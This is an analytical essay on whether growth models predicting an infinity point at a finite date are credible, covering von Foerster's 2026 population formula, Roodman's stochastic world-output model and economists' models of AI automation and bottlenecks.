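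They also explained why the data could fit either description. A hyperbola's doubling time keeps shrinking, but a process that moves in steps cannot respond faster than once per step. The two descriptions are almost impossible to tell apart until the doubling time shrinks to about one step. The process then leaves the hyperbola and continues with some kind of very fast but finite growth.

For example, if dA/dt = 0.05A² and A starts at 1, A becomes infinite at t = 20. The table compares this growth with the values from adding 0.05A² once per unit of time.

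| Time | Continuous growth | Growth in steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| 15 | 4.0 | 3.3 |
| 19 | 20 | 7.1 |
| 20 | infinity point | 9.6 |
| 25 | no value | 2,073 |
| 28 | no value | about 3 × 10¹⁷ |

The gap is small for the first ten steps and widens over the last five or so. A continuous curve is therefore a good approximation when the steps are short compared with the time left. Shops can change prices every day, so a curve fitted to several years of inflation loses little accuracy. If a generation of AI models takes six months, an infinity date two years away is only four generations away, so a continuous model is unreliable from the start.

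The inflation equations also allow a case that fits neither type of explosion. With some settings, the price itself goes to infinity, but with others only its rate of increase does. This second case is not Type I, which requires the growth rate to stay finite, or Type II, which requires the quantity itself to become infinite.

### Is a model that predicts infinity worthless?

Nothing in the world becomes infinite, but a model that predicts infinity may still be useful for forecasting and shouldn't be rejected for that reason alone. Trammell and Korinek write that basic physics rules out both a Type II explosion and exponential growth that lasts forever. At 2 percent a year, an economy would grow by a factor of 10⁸⁶ in 10,000 years, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Economists still use exponential models, with good results, over periods of decades.

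A growth model is better judged by how far it holds before it fails. Ord replies that a hyperbola can be right until close to a distant ceiling, and a numerical example shows how. Suppose A follows the rule f = A^1.1 until some ceiling stops it abruptly at a trillion times its starting value. The hyperbolic model is right for the first 9.4 years and wrong afterwards. An exponential with the same initial growth rate never predicts anything infinite, but it is a much worse model, because by that time it gives only about 12,000 times the starting value, which is too low by a factor of 85 million.

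This reply supports a kind of model but doesn't show that any particular one is right. The example assumed that the hyperbola was right. In practice, a forecaster has limited data and has to show that a hyperbola fits it better than the alternatives do. Rising growth rates are not enough to show this. Ord imagines an AI measure that grows by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the one after. If the pattern continued, the measure would grow roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months, and would be finite at every date, though many people would take the early data for the start of a hyperbola.

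Random shocks make the task harder. Kendiukhov simulated the hyperbolic rule from the table above and added noise that grew with A. Without noise, growth exploded after 25 periods. With noise, it exploded after about 26, 85 or 180 periods in different runs, and in some runs it did not explode within 200. Kendiukhov concludes convincingly that noise can make hyperbolic growth look exponential. The further claim that nobody could mistake exponential growth for hyperbolic is unconvincing, because people made that mistake when they fitted a hyperbola to METR's measurements of AI.

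### What remains of the forecast near the infinity date

For a power rule, dA/dt = kA^p, the time left until the infinity point is 1/((p − 1)g), where g is the current growth rate. A quantity growing at a continuous rate of 46 percent a year (doubling every 18 months) is about 2.2 years from infinity if p is 2 and about 22 years away if p is 1.1. The date therefore depends heavily on an exponent that is hard to measure.

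If the exponent is right, the infinity date is the latest date by which the growth rule must stop applying. Hyperinflation has to end, and Sornette and colleagues value their hyperbolic model because it gives an end date, whereas a double exponential curve could go on for ever. They expect the real end to come somewhat earlier, because governments and central banks have to act before prices approach infinity. Their curves fitted well for Germany, Hungary, Peru and Bolivia. In Brazil, Israel and Nicaragua, the acceleration had apparently begun to fade before the records ended.

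Kendiukhov draws on earlier work by Johansen and Sornette to propose a more ambitious reading, that an infinity in a model signals an abrupt "change of regime" in the world. Hyperinflation does tend to end this way, when a government brings in a new currency or policy. But a growth rule can also stop applying without any upheaval. In the example with a minimum generation time of one month, the only change is that the rounds stop getting shorter. A forecaster can infer from the infinity date that the growth rule must stop applying by then, but not whether growth will continue at a steady rate, level off or collapse, or whether the change will be noticeable.

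How large the quantity is near that date also depends on the growth rule. Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, assumes that each fixed addition to knowledge multiplies the speed of computers by a fixed factor. While people do the research, knowledge grows steadily and computer speed grows exponentially. Once computers do the research, knowledge grows at a rate proportional to their speed, and both knowledge and speed become infinite on the same date.

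Suppose computers had been doubling in speed every two years. The infinity point then comes 2.9 years after computers take over the research. One second before it, computers are about 90 million times faster than at the start, but knowledge has grown only as much as people would have added in 53 years. A billionth of a second before it, knowledge has grown by as much as people would have added in 113 years. If the process broke down at that point, the world would have gained about a century of progress in under three years, which would transform human affairs but fall far short of infinite knowledge.

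### Infinite on which scale?

Moravec's two quantities describe a single process, so the choice of what to measure changes how explosive it looks. Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose Elo ratings have risen roughly linearly. An extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds of beating a given opponent by ten, so the same progress is exponential when measured in odds. Taking the logarithm of a measure can also turn a double exponential into an ordinary exponential, which is no longer a Type I explosion. An infinity point remains after taking the logarithm, because if a quantity passes every finite level, so does its logarithm.

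An infinity at a finite date can disappear when the scale is changed. Physicists once thought that something became infinite at the event horizon of a black hole, because the first mathematical description had an infinity there. Decades later they established that this infinity came from the choice of coordinates, while the infinity at the centre remained in any coordinates they used. A machine that stops making mistakes has an infinite mean time between failures, which is a similar artifact.

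This weakens Kendiukhov's claim that a "strong" singularity, defined as machine intelligence becoming infinite at a finite date, would include every other kind because an infinite value exceeds any threshold. The claim holds only if the measure of intelligence covers every ability that matters. Many recent models of an intelligence explosion use computing efficiency as the measure, which might not cover them all. Ord notes that much of the recent progress in AI came from training on problems whose answers a computer can check. Even with unlimited computing power, systems trained this way might stay below human level on questions whose answers a computer can't check.

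## Infinity dates fitted to world population and output

The best-known infinity date comes from world population figures. In November 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois published a curve in *Science* that followed two thousand years of world population and reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. When that day came, about 8.3 billion people were alive.

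### Friday the thirteenth

Von Foerster's team worked from 24 estimates of world population, dated from the time of Christ to 1958. Biologists commonly assume that members of a population compete for food and space, so that growth slows as numbers rise. Von Foerster thought people were different because they can communicate. A larger population can cooperate on a larger scale against nature, so its growth rate might rise with its size. The best-fitting curve of this kind was

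N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t is the year. Its typical error was about 7 percent. Apart from a tiny difference in the exponent, this is the simplest hyperbola, dA/dt = kA².

The team gave the date an uncertainty of five and a half years either way, so the exact day meant nothing. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* called the equations "earnest and scholarly". The date was a Friday the thirteenth and also von Foerster's birthday. The economist David Roodman thinks the team chose a Friday the thirteenth tongue in cheek (*Modeling the Human Trajectory*, 2020).

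The table compares the formula with the actual figures, with population in billions.

| Year | Population, formula | Population, actual | Yearly growth, formula | Yearly growth, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 1.7% | 2.1% |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 2.7% | 1.7% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 | 3.7% | 1.3% |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.8 | 14% | 1.0% |

For three decades, world population was larger than the formula predicted. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, noted that it was still above the prediction in 1994, halfway to doomsday. By then the growth rate had been departing from the formula for years. It peaked at 2.1 percent in the late 1960s and then fell, while the formula required it to keep rising. In 1990, the size of the population would still have supported the formula, even though the growth rate already refuted it. The formula gives a population of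 about 60 trillion for the day before the infinity point.

### What Charlemagne could have predicted

Von Foerster's team also claimed that earlier rulers could have predicted doomsday from the formula and the population evidence of their own times: Charlemagne to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30.

This accuracy probably comes from hindsight, so it doesn't prove that one curve had held for over a thousand years. The constants in the formula came from data that ran to 1958. With the finished formula, one population figure is enough to calculate the date, and a 25% error in that figure moves a date 1,200 years away by about 300 years.

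A fairer test would give Charlemagne only the data up to his own time. The *Atlas of World Population History* (1978) by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, the standard source for early population, puts the world at 170 million people in the year 1 and 220 million in 800. A simple hyperbola through those two points reaches infinity in about 3500. Nobody knows the population in 800 to within 10 percent, and a figure 10 percent higher would move the date to just before 2700, while one 10 percent lower would move it to after 5600.

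The infinity date also changes when the second point is more recent. The figures for the years 1 and 1700 give a date of about 2360, and those for 1 and 1900 give about 2120. If growth had followed a single hyperbola throughout the period, all of these dates would agree. Inaccurate figures may explain some of the drift, but the dates would also drift if growth sped up more abruptly than a hyperbola allows.

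### More people, more ideas

Von Foerster offered cooperation as a cause without saying how it worked. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer gave a mechanism with two parts.

The first comes from Thomas Malthus. For most of history, people lived close to subsistence. When a better crop or plough raised food production, more children survived, and population grew until income per person fell back to its earlier level. Population therefore kept pace with technology.

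The second part is that anyone might invent something, and everyone else can then use the idea without using it up. Thomas Jefferson compared this to a man who lights his candle from Jefferson's and "receives light without darkening me". Twice as many people should therefore improve everyone's technology twice as fast.

Let output be T·N^a, where T is technology, N is population and a is below 1 because the amount of land is fixed. If income per person stays constant, N must be proportional to T^(1/(1−a)). If technology grows at the rate gN, where g is a constant, population grows at the rate gN/(1−a), so its growth rate is proportional to its size, which is the hyperbolic rule.

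Kremer tested this on a population series reaching back a million years. In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, Roodman (2020) reports that Kremer's estimates correspond to feedback exponents of about 2.0 and 2.2, close to von Foerster's.

Kremer also had evidence that did not depend on the shape of a curve. Around 10,000 BCE, melting ice raised sea levels and cut the Old World, the Americas, Australia and Tasmania off from one another. By 1500, the Old World had the most people and the most advanced technology, followed on both counts by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, as the theory predicts. But there are only four cases, and larger regions also tended to have more plants and animals that people could domesticate.

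The mechanism does not by itself require an infinity point. Kremer adapted his model from one the demographer Ronald Lee published in 1988, in which population and technology also push each other up. Lee made growth rates depend on the logarithms of population and technology, so his model can produce double exponential growth, which is finite at every date. Kremer's version allows an infinity point. Early population figures are much too rough to show which version is right.

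A good fit also does not identify the mechanism. Bellina and colleagues obtain the same hyperbola for population by counting pairs of people, because reproduction requires two people. Their account is less convincing than Kremer's because it implies that a woman has twice as many children if there are twice as many men in the world.

### When richer people had fewer children

Kremer's loop depends on extra output producing extra people. The demographic transition, the change from high death and birth rates to low ones, broke that link. Death rates usually fall first, so population grows quickly for some decades. Growth then slows as families have fewer children.

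The economist Oded Galor argues that technology itself was the main cause of the fall in birth rates. In his account, as production came to require more skill, parents had fewer children and spent more on educating each one. Worldwide, births per woman fell from 4.97 in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s.

Von Foerster had called for almost exactly this fall in birth rates. He expected food production to keep up with population, so that people's descendants would be "squeezed to death" rather than starve. To prevent this, he proposed a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would cut the birth rate by about half, to a little over two children per family. He did not foresee that most parents would choose to have fewer children, though some governments, especially China's, used force.

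*Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021) dates the break in the loop to about 1880, when the demographic transition was under way in the richest countries. World population growth kept rising until the 1960s because poorer countries went through the transition later. If Kremer's mechanism was right, growth in the leading economies should have stopped accelerating soon after the break, and output per person there has in fact grown by about 2 percent a year since 1900, with no upward trend.

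This supports the mechanism, since the hyperbola stopped fitting the data after the mechanism lost one of its parts, but it counts against every infinity date that assumes the loop is still running. Davidson's larger question, whether AI systems could replace the missing people, depends on evidence about AI, not population records.

### 2052, or perhaps 2078

Forty years after von Foerster, the physicists Johansen and Sornette (2001) looked for a common infinity date in population and the economy. In *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, they used world population and output since the year 0 and stock market indices, including an American one extended back to 1790. They concluded that population and the economic series were compatible with an infinity in 2052, give or take ten years.

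Their simplest fit to population put the infinity point at 2078. The same kind of curve gave 2068 for the Dow Jones index and 2067 for the S&P index. They found these dates unreliable because many different curves fitted the noisy data almost equally well. They therefore added waves to the curve that shorten as it approaches the infinity point. Sornette had used similar waves to study stock market crashes and the breaking of materials under stress.

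The waves are also the weak part of the analysis, because extra parameters nearly always improve a fit. Adding the waves moved the population date by about 25 years. The stock indices were not much of a check either, because Johansen and Sornette left inflation in them. They tried removing 4 percent a year to correct for it and found a similar pattern, but said the resulting numbers were unreliable.

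They knew that population growth had peaked around 1970, some 80 years before their date. They answered that growth in real systems levels off before reaching infinity, and that 80 years is only 4 percent of the 2,000 years they studied. In their view, humanity had already entered the transition to a new regime. They were right that the old pattern of population growth was ending. But the slowdown since 1970 is not evidence for 2052 if a speed-up would also have fitted the theory.

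### Roodman's random history

Roodman wrote his 2020 studies for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that wanted to know whether very fast growth was plausible. He used gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, from 10,000 BCE to 2019. Over that period it rose from $1.6 billion to $73.6 trillion in 1990 dollars.

Earlier researchers had drawn a smooth curve and treated departures from it as errors. Roodman wanted a model in which events such as the Black Death change what happens afterwards. He borrowed a method from finance, where analysts use it to model share prices. In simplified form, his equation is

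growth rate = s·y^B + δ + a random shock,

where y is world output, s sets the strength of the feedback and δ allows for slow decay. If B is above zero, output can become infinite at a finite date. Roodman's preferred estimate of B is 0.55, a feedback exponent of 1.55.

Because growth depends on the level already reached, early luck compounds. When Roodman ran the fitted model repeatedly from 10,000 BCE, output became infinite by 3000 BCE in one run but was still finite in 5000 CE in others. The median date was 1527. Starting from actual output in 2019, the median was 2047, with a 95 percent range of 16 years either way. The model gave a chance of about 1 in 10⁶⁹ that output would never become infinite, although Roodman had hoped that randomness would make the infinity avoidable.

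In the model, fast growth arrives somewhat earlier than the infinity date. Davidson's post *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* notes that the model gives a 50 percent chance that yearly growth will reach at least 30 percent by 2043, a rate that would itself count as a singularity.

Roodman argues that the model is more than curve fitting. In the standard theory of economic growth, which Robert Solow developed in the 1950s, growth is steady because the theory assumes that labour and technology grow at fixed rates. Roodman instead let output feed back into every input. Suppose that an economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology and produces one unit of output. If a generation's investment doubles all four, output quadruples, because people have twice the resources and use them twice as well. With four times as much to invest, the next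 generation can triple every input, and output rises ninefold, to 36.

Solow distinguished unbounded growth from an infinity point by joking that it is one thing to say a quantity will eventually pass any bound, and another to say it will do so "before Christmas". Roodman answers that real innovations take time to spread, so output would become enormous but not infinite.

Roodman also showed that the same kind of model can end in collapse. When he added natural resources that economic activity depletes, output took off a thousand years sooner, exhausted the resources and fell almost to zero. He hopes this is unrealistic, since people would change their behaviour along the way. He takes the infinity as a sign that the world economy is unstable and could shoot up, crash or do both.

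### How well the model did

World output mostly stays between the 40th and 60th percentiles of Roodman's simulated histories. This is limited evidence for the model because he had fitted it to the same history. He therefore ran a harder test, fitting the model only to data before a given date and comparing its predictions with what happened next.

The model's predictions were too low during the industrial revolution and have been too high since 1990. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the predictions, and output in 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th. If the model were right, any three given observations would all be that high about once in a thousand times. Every observation since 1990 has been low relative to the predictions. AI Impacts, a research group, similarly found in *Historical economic growth trends* that growth over the past half-century has fallen far behind the long-term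 trend. A forecaster who fitted a smooth acceleration to a sudden jump followed by steady growth would make the same kind of errors.

The infinity date has also moved later as data were added. Roodman's median date was 2031 using data through 2000 and 2047 using data through 2019, so the infinity was 31 years away in 2000 and still 28 years away in 2019. On the straight-line version of his curve, world output should have grown by more than 7 percent a year between 2019 and 2025, but it grew by about 3 percent.

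| Fit | Data | Infinity date |
|---|---|---|
| Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot | Population to 1958 | 2026 ± 5.5 years |
| Johansen and Sornette, plain curve | Population to 1998 | 2078 |
| Johansen and Sornette, with waves | Population and economic series | 2052 ± 10 years |
| Roodman, stopped early | World output to 2000 | 2031 |
| Roodman, preferred | World output to 2019 | 2047 ± 16 years |
| Roodman, population only | Population to 2019 | 2175, with a standard error of 48 years |

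The last two rows use the same method and cover the same period, but their dates are 128 years apart because population growth has slowed much more than output growth. The choice of what to count therefore changes the date by far more than the margins of error.

### Hanson's separate periods

The economist Robin Hanson had already modelled two million years of world output as a sequence of periods of steady exponential growth, rather than a single accelerating curve (Hanson 2000). He called these periods growth modes, and the main ones were hunting, farming and industry. Each new mode grew roughly a hundred times faster than the last. By his estimates, output doubled about every 225,000 years under hunting, every 900 years under farming, and every few decades or less under industry.

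In the simplest version, all the modes exist from the beginning and total output is their sum. Suppose farming grows by 0.1 percent a year, and industry, which starts at a thousandth of farming's size, grows by 3 percent. For about 150 years, the growth rate of total output hardly changes. Over the next 150 years, industry goes from a tenth of the economy to nine tenths, and overall growth rises from 0.4 to 2.7 percent before levelling off near 3. Someone who saw only the rise could easily fit a hyperbola to it and calculate an infinity date.

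A sum of a few exponentials is finite at every date. Hanson's account still allows for a singularity, because he thought a new growth mode might begin within a century, with output doubling in days or weeks. Roodman objects that output could still become infinite at a finite date if that mode led to a still faster one, and so on. He is right about the arithmetic, since if each mode lasts a hundredth as long as the one before, infinitely many of them take only about 1 percent longer than the first. But Hanson had only three modes to extrapolate from, and nothing in the data supports an endless series.

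### What the early figures rest on

Whether history followed a smooth curve or a few jumps depends on growth before 1700, and the figures for that period are very poor. Kremer and Roodman both relied on McEvedy and Jones's atlas. In *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, the economic historian Timothy Guinnane (2023) examined the atlas and found that its figures before 1500 are little more than guesses for most countries. McEvedy and Jones themselves joked that they occasionally pulled numbers out of the sky.

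Guinnane points out that McEvedy and Jones often estimated a region's population from their view of its economy. If they thought a region had productive farming, they assigned it more people. This is Guinnane's most damaging point for theories of growth, because an economist who finds that population rose with technology may only be rediscovering what McEvedy and Jones assumed.

Rounding causes another problem. The atlas gives 4 million people in 10,000 BCE and 5 million in 5000 BCE. If both figures are correct to the nearest million, growth between those dates could have been anywhere from zero to about twice the rate that the rounded numbers imply. Economists can often allow for random errors, which tend to cancel out, but rounding errors depend on the true value and do not tend to cancel out.

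Guinnane is mainly concerned with figures for single countries. The Long Now Foundation points out that well-known economists such as Daron Acemoglu have used such figures in influential work. World totals may be more accurate, since some national errors cancel out. Roodman adds that published world totals rarely differ by more than 30 percent, but he concedes that they are not independent, because scholars have copied and adjusted one another's numbers for decades. The figures for the year 1 differ much more. Von Foerster's formula gives 95 million people, McEvedy and Jones give 170 million, and Johansen and Sornette cite about 300 million.

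The population figures for the period before farming are even worse. Hanson rejected older estimates as "forty year old speculations" and used newer ones, including half a million people between 1 million and 500,000 years ago. Roodman checked the source of that figure. It was supposed to come from multiplying an area of 34.5 million square kilometres by 0.28 people per square kilometre, but that gives 9.7 million. The anthropologist who had published the figure readily assumed there was a mistake when Roodman wrote to him.

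The output figures require further guesswork. Roodman assumed a subsistence income of $400 a year in 10,000 BCE, and he filled gaps in the data before 1500 by letting income per person rise and fall with population. Historians think that incomes in Europe rose after the Black Death because fewer workers shared the land, but in Roodman's series, world income per person falls from $551 in 1300 to $541 in 1400.

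Roodman's infinity date changes surprisingly little when the early data are adjusted. Another research team had put the uncertainty in world population at 100 percent for 10,000 BCE, 75 percent for the year 1 and 25 percent for 1700. When Roodman scaled all the early output figures down in line with these ranges, the median date moved from 2047 to 2050. Scaling them up moved it to 2043. The date depends mostly on recent centuries, for which the data are better. Errors in the early data matter more for the claim that a single law has governed growth for twelve thousand years, because errors that differ from one century to the next would change the shape of the curve.

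### One curve or a few jumps?

In *Does economic history point toward a singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, tested whether growth had risen in step with the size of the economy from the beginning of farming until the twentieth century. Everyone agrees that growth sped up during the industrial revolution, but the two accounts differ over the long farming period before it. Kremer's theory predicts a steady rise in the growth rate during that period, whereas the theory of separate jumps does not.

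McEvedy and Jones's own figures, taken at face value, give the following averages.

| Period | World population, millions | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000–5000 BCE | 4 to 5 | 0.004% |
| 5000–1000 BCE | 5 to 50 | 0.06% |
| 1000 BCE–1 CE | 50 to 170 | 0.12% |
| 1–1000 | 170 to 265 | 0.04% |
| 1000–1500 | 265 to 425 | 0.09% |
| 1500–1700 | 425 to 610 | 0.18% |
| 1700–1900 | 610 to 1,625 | 0.49% |

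Growth was slower in the first millennium CE than in the millennium before it, although there were far more people to have ideas. The farming period does not look like a clean exponential either. Garfinkel thinks the most likely alternative to the hyperbola is that growth within each era was irregular, and that the conditions of the time kept it below some rough maximum. Before industry, for instance, nearly all energy came from plants and muscles, few people could read, and organised research hardly existed.

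Garfinkel fitted a growth equation to the population data up to 1700 and estimated Roodman's B at between about −0.2 and 0.5. A value of zero means exponential growth, so the preindustrial data do not establish that the growth rate was rising. But they don't rule out a fairly strong acceleration, because the range extends almost to Roodman's figure of 0.55. Garfinkel puts little weight on the result because the data are poor.

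Garfinkel also looked at studies that use radiocarbon dates from archaeological sites to estimate past population. They suggest that growth surged at different times in different regions, around when intensive farming began in each. This is better evidence for jumps because it does not come from the atlas. He still thinks there is about a one-in-three chance that the radiocarbon data are useless for this question.

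The AI researcher Paul Christiano defended the accelerating view in the discussion under *Does economic history point toward a singularity*. If the economy grew fivefold between the years 0 and 1700, he argued, the same rate over the previous ten thousand years would have produced 13,000-fold growth. Nobody thinks that happened, so growth must have been faster after the year 0 than on average before it. The argument is good, but Christiano acknowledged that it depends heavily on the estimate for the year 0. If that estimate is too low, and the economy only doubled by 1500, the same calculation gives about 100-fold growth, which is far more plausible. His comparison also includes the slow millennia before farming spread, and both sides accept that farming brought an acceleration.

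Christiano also objects that a story with three separate modes has more adjustable parts than a single curve, and so needs better evidence. Garfinkel answers that the three kinds of economy really were different. Historians can name what changed, even if they disagree about which change mattered most.

Roodman objected that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether B equals 1, even though any value above zero leads to infinity. Garfinkel accepted the criticism. Roodman accepted that growth may have come in episodes, and that these may all be over, since his own model had failed to predict the industrial revolution. In *A note on historical economic growth*, Holden Karnofsky, then a head of Open Philanthropy, still called the record a "reasonable (though ambiguous) fit" with accelerating growth.

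### The chance of another acceleration

No plausible error in the data could remove the overall acceleration. World output took thousands of years to double in early farming times and doubled between 2000 and 2019. Kremer's mechanism remains a good explanation for part of this acceleration. The infinity dates are much less credible, because the first has passed and the later ones depend on a feedback that weakened more than a century ago in the countries where growth was fastest.

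Even if growth has sped up in separate jumps, another jump is possible. Garfinkel suggests that since the growth rate has jumped twice, a forecaster who knew nothing else should give better than even odds of at least one more jump. This estimate doesn't include a date by which the jump should happen, and the chance of one by any particular date depends on how one measures time.

Measured by calendar time, two accelerations in 120 centuries would imply only about a 1 percent chance of another by 2100. Christiano prefers to count doublings of output, because a larger and faster economy changes more in a year. World output has doubled between 15 and 16 times since 10,000 BCE, so there has been about one acceleration every eight doublings. At 3 percent growth, output will double about three more times by 2100, which makes the chance of another acceleration about one in three. Christiano would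 lower such a figure somewhat because growth has been slowing for decades. Two events are too few to show which way of counting is right, but both are used to forecast a jump to a faster rate of growth and don't give an infinity date.

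## Economists' tests and the bottleneck objection

Population stopped driving faster growth when richer families began having fewer children. Machines could restore the lost feedback if they could do everything that workers do. Extra output would again add workers, because an economy can build as many machines as it can pay for, without the twenty years it takes to raise a person. Economists have worked out when this would make growth accelerate and when it would make output reach an infinity point. They disagree mainly about the tasks that machines would take over last.

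### How automation speeds up growth

Aghion and colleagues start from a model by the economist Joseph Zeira, in which production consists of many tasks. People do some of them, and capital (machines, buildings and software) does the rest. Output is

Y = A·K^α·L^(1−α)

where A is technology, K is capital, L is labour and α is the share of tasks that capital does. Better technology raises output directly, and it does so again through the extra machines that the higher output pays for. If technology improves at the rate g, output per person therefore grows at the rate g/(1 − α). With g at 1 percent, growth is 1.5 percent a year when machines do a third of the tasks, 3 percent when they do two thirds and 10 percent when they do nine tenths.

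On this model, automation should have made growth accelerate throughout the twentieth century, but American growth was roughly steady. Aghion and colleagues explain this with what the economist William Baumol called the "cost disease". When one sector becomes much more productive, its products get cheaper and it shrinks as a share of the economy, as farming has. Sectors that improve slowly then make up more of the economy and hold back overall growth.

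Whether this happens depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. In Zeira's model it is exactly 1. Below 1, every task is essential, because no amount of one can make up for a complete lack of another. Aghion and colleagues simulated such an economy, in which machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year. Growth settles at a steady rate. Workers end up doing almost none of the tasks but still earn about two thirds of all income, because their few tasks are scarce and expensive.

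### Four routes to an explosion

Full automation removes the slow tasks. If machines do all the work of making goods, output is AK and grows at rate g + sA, where s is the share of output invested in new capital. This is the Type I example from earlier.

In their second example, people still make the goods but machines do all the research. New ideas arrive at the rate dA/dt = K·A^φ, where φ is positive if existing ideas make new ones easier to find and negative if the easy discoveries are used up. More ideas raise output, more output allows investment in more machines, and the machines find more ideas. If φ is above zero, this loop produces a Type II explosion. Aghion and colleagues illustrate it with the simpler rule dA/dt = A^(1+φ), which is the power rule from earlier with p = 1 + φ.

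They point out that this simpler rule produces no explosion if φ is zero or negative, so even fully automated research might not lead to one. That result no longer holds if machines also make all the goods. Capital then grows at the rate sA, and combining the two equations gives approximately dA/dt = sA²/(2 − φ), which is hyperbolic however negative φ is. As long as investment outpaces wear and tear, harder research only delays the infinity point.

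The third example needs only partial automation. It keeps the elasticity at 1 and lets machines do a share α of the work in making goods and a share β in research:

Y = A^σ·K^α·L^(1−α) and dA/dt = K^β·S^λ·A^φ

Here S is a fixed number of researchers, λ is the strength of their contribution and σ is the strength of the effect of ideas on output. The condition for an infinity point is that

γ = [σ/(1 − α)] × [β/(1 − φ)]

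is above 1. The first bracket is the percentage by which capital eventually rises when ideas increase by 1 percent, and the second is the percentage by which ideas eventually rise when capital increases by 1 percent. If their product is above 1, each trip around the loop adds more than the last. When α, β and φ are all one half, this requires σ to be above one half. If σ is 1 but ideas get much harder to find (φ = −2), machines would have to do more than three quarters of the work in both goods and research.

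This condition has not changed, but its original proof contained a mistake, which the economist Phil Trammell found and fixed. Jones (2026), in *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth*, posted a shorter correct proof that ChatGPT 5.2 Pro wrote when Jones gave it the problem. This proof replaces K and A with k = K^(1−α) and a = A^(1−φ). Apart from depreciation, the growth of k then depends only on a, and the growth of a only on k. It follows that a eventually grows at least as fast as a constant times a^η, where η is above 1 exactly when γ is. By the integral test, a then becomes infinite at a finite date when η is above 1.

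In the last example, an AI system improves its own intelligence by a hyperbolic rule. Even infinite intelligence does not give infinite output if production also needs physical work. Output explodes only if the AI can keep raising the productivity of physical tasks without limit, and Aghion and colleagues note that this productivity may have a fixed upper bound.

### The house that needs a builder

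Suppose every house requires one designer's work for a year and one builder's work for a year. A firm with 50 designers and 50 builders finishes 50 houses a year. If AI then does an infinite amount of design work for free, the firm still finishes 50 houses, because it has only 50 builders. If the designers retrain as builders, it can finish 100. After that, output rises only if the firm finds more builders, faster builders or robots that can build.

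Most production is more flexible than this. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, give a formula for the general case. If machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of the economy, and nothing else changes, output is multiplied by (1/(1 − s))^(e/(1−e)), where e is the elasticity of substitution. If the people and equipment that did those tasks move to the remaining ones and are just as useful there, output is multiplied by a further 1/(1 − s).

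| Share of the economy with infinite productivity | Output multiple, e = 0.3 | The same, if freed inputs move | Output multiple, e = 0.5 | The same, if freed inputs move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.02 | 1.04 |
| 33% (half of all labour income) | 1.2 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| 90% | 2.7 | 27 | 10 | 100 |

Jones and Tonetti use an elasticity of 0.3 and the no-movement case for software and for the cognitive tasks in the second row. They stress how small the gains are. Infinitely good software would raise output by about 1 percent, and infinitely good cognitive work would raise it by less than a fifth. These figures are correct for the short run, but the gain in the bottom row is much larger. Once machines do nine tenths of the work, the economy could be 27 times as large despite a bottleneck in the last tenth, provided that people can move into that tenth.

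The argument therefore rules out infinite output as long as one essential task improves only slowly, but it does not by itself rule out very large growth. The size of that growth depends on the elasticity, which economists have trouble measuring. Jones and Tonetti cite a review of many studies with an average estimate of 0.3 for capital and labour, and argue that the figure for individual tasks should be lower. They also note that computing power has increased enormously since 2000 while computers' share of business income fell from about 4.3 percent to 3.0 percent, as one would expect if computing cannot easily replace other inputs. This is good evidence about the computers of that period but weaker evidence about AI that can take over whole jobs, because each task such AI takes over removes a bottleneck.

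Aghion and colleagues give a similar example over a longer period. The fastest computers became about 10¹¹ times faster between the Second World War and 2016, but economic growth did not accelerate. Power plants improved only modestly, because thermodynamics limits how much of their heat can become useful work. Aghion and colleagues also describe an economic bottleneck. If machines made each invention obsolete almost at once, nobody would profit from paying people to do the research that still required humans, and innovation could slow down.

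### Weak links in the next century

Jones and Tonetti call tasks of this kind "weak links" and estimate how much they have mattered. They conclude that machines have improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people at the tasks each does. If no more tasks had been automated after 1950, the American private business sector would have lost at least 87 percent of its later productivity growth. Most of the benefit came from moving work from people to machines, so that more of the work could improve at the machines' pace.

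These numbers depend on a measurement that they call "heroic". They asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the tasks in each industry and judge which were automated in each decade. If the true rate of automation was only half the tool's estimate, the estimated gap between machines and people in private business falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. Automation may well have been important, but the size of its effect is very uncertain.

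They then simulated future growth, with automation in research as well as production. In one version, machines keep improving at the pace seen across private business. Growth rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 percent higher than they would be at today's growth rate. In the other version, the whole economy improves at the pace of the computer industry. Growth starts at 4.2 percent, passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040.

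For each version they considered three possible outcomes. If people must always do 3 percent of the tasks, growth eventually falls to 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which people improve. If the human share shrinks towards zero without reaching it, growth in the private-business version climbs very slowly towards 19 percent a year. If machines take over every task, output becomes infinite, and at the computer industry's pace this happens before 2060. In the private-business version the three paths are almost identical for 75 years, so nobody could tell from growth figures which one the economy was on.

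The middle ending depends on a number that works like γ. If it is above 1, there is an infinity point. The number is 2.06 at the computer industry's pace and 0.95 for private business. By Jones and Tonetti's approximate formula, the private-business figure would pass 1 if people's tasks became automated at 1.75 percent a year instead of the 1.7 percent they estimated. Their data are much too rough to distinguish those two rates. Their forecast of slow growth over the next few decades is more reliable than any conclusion about infinity, because growth is slow when the number is near 1, whether just above or just below.

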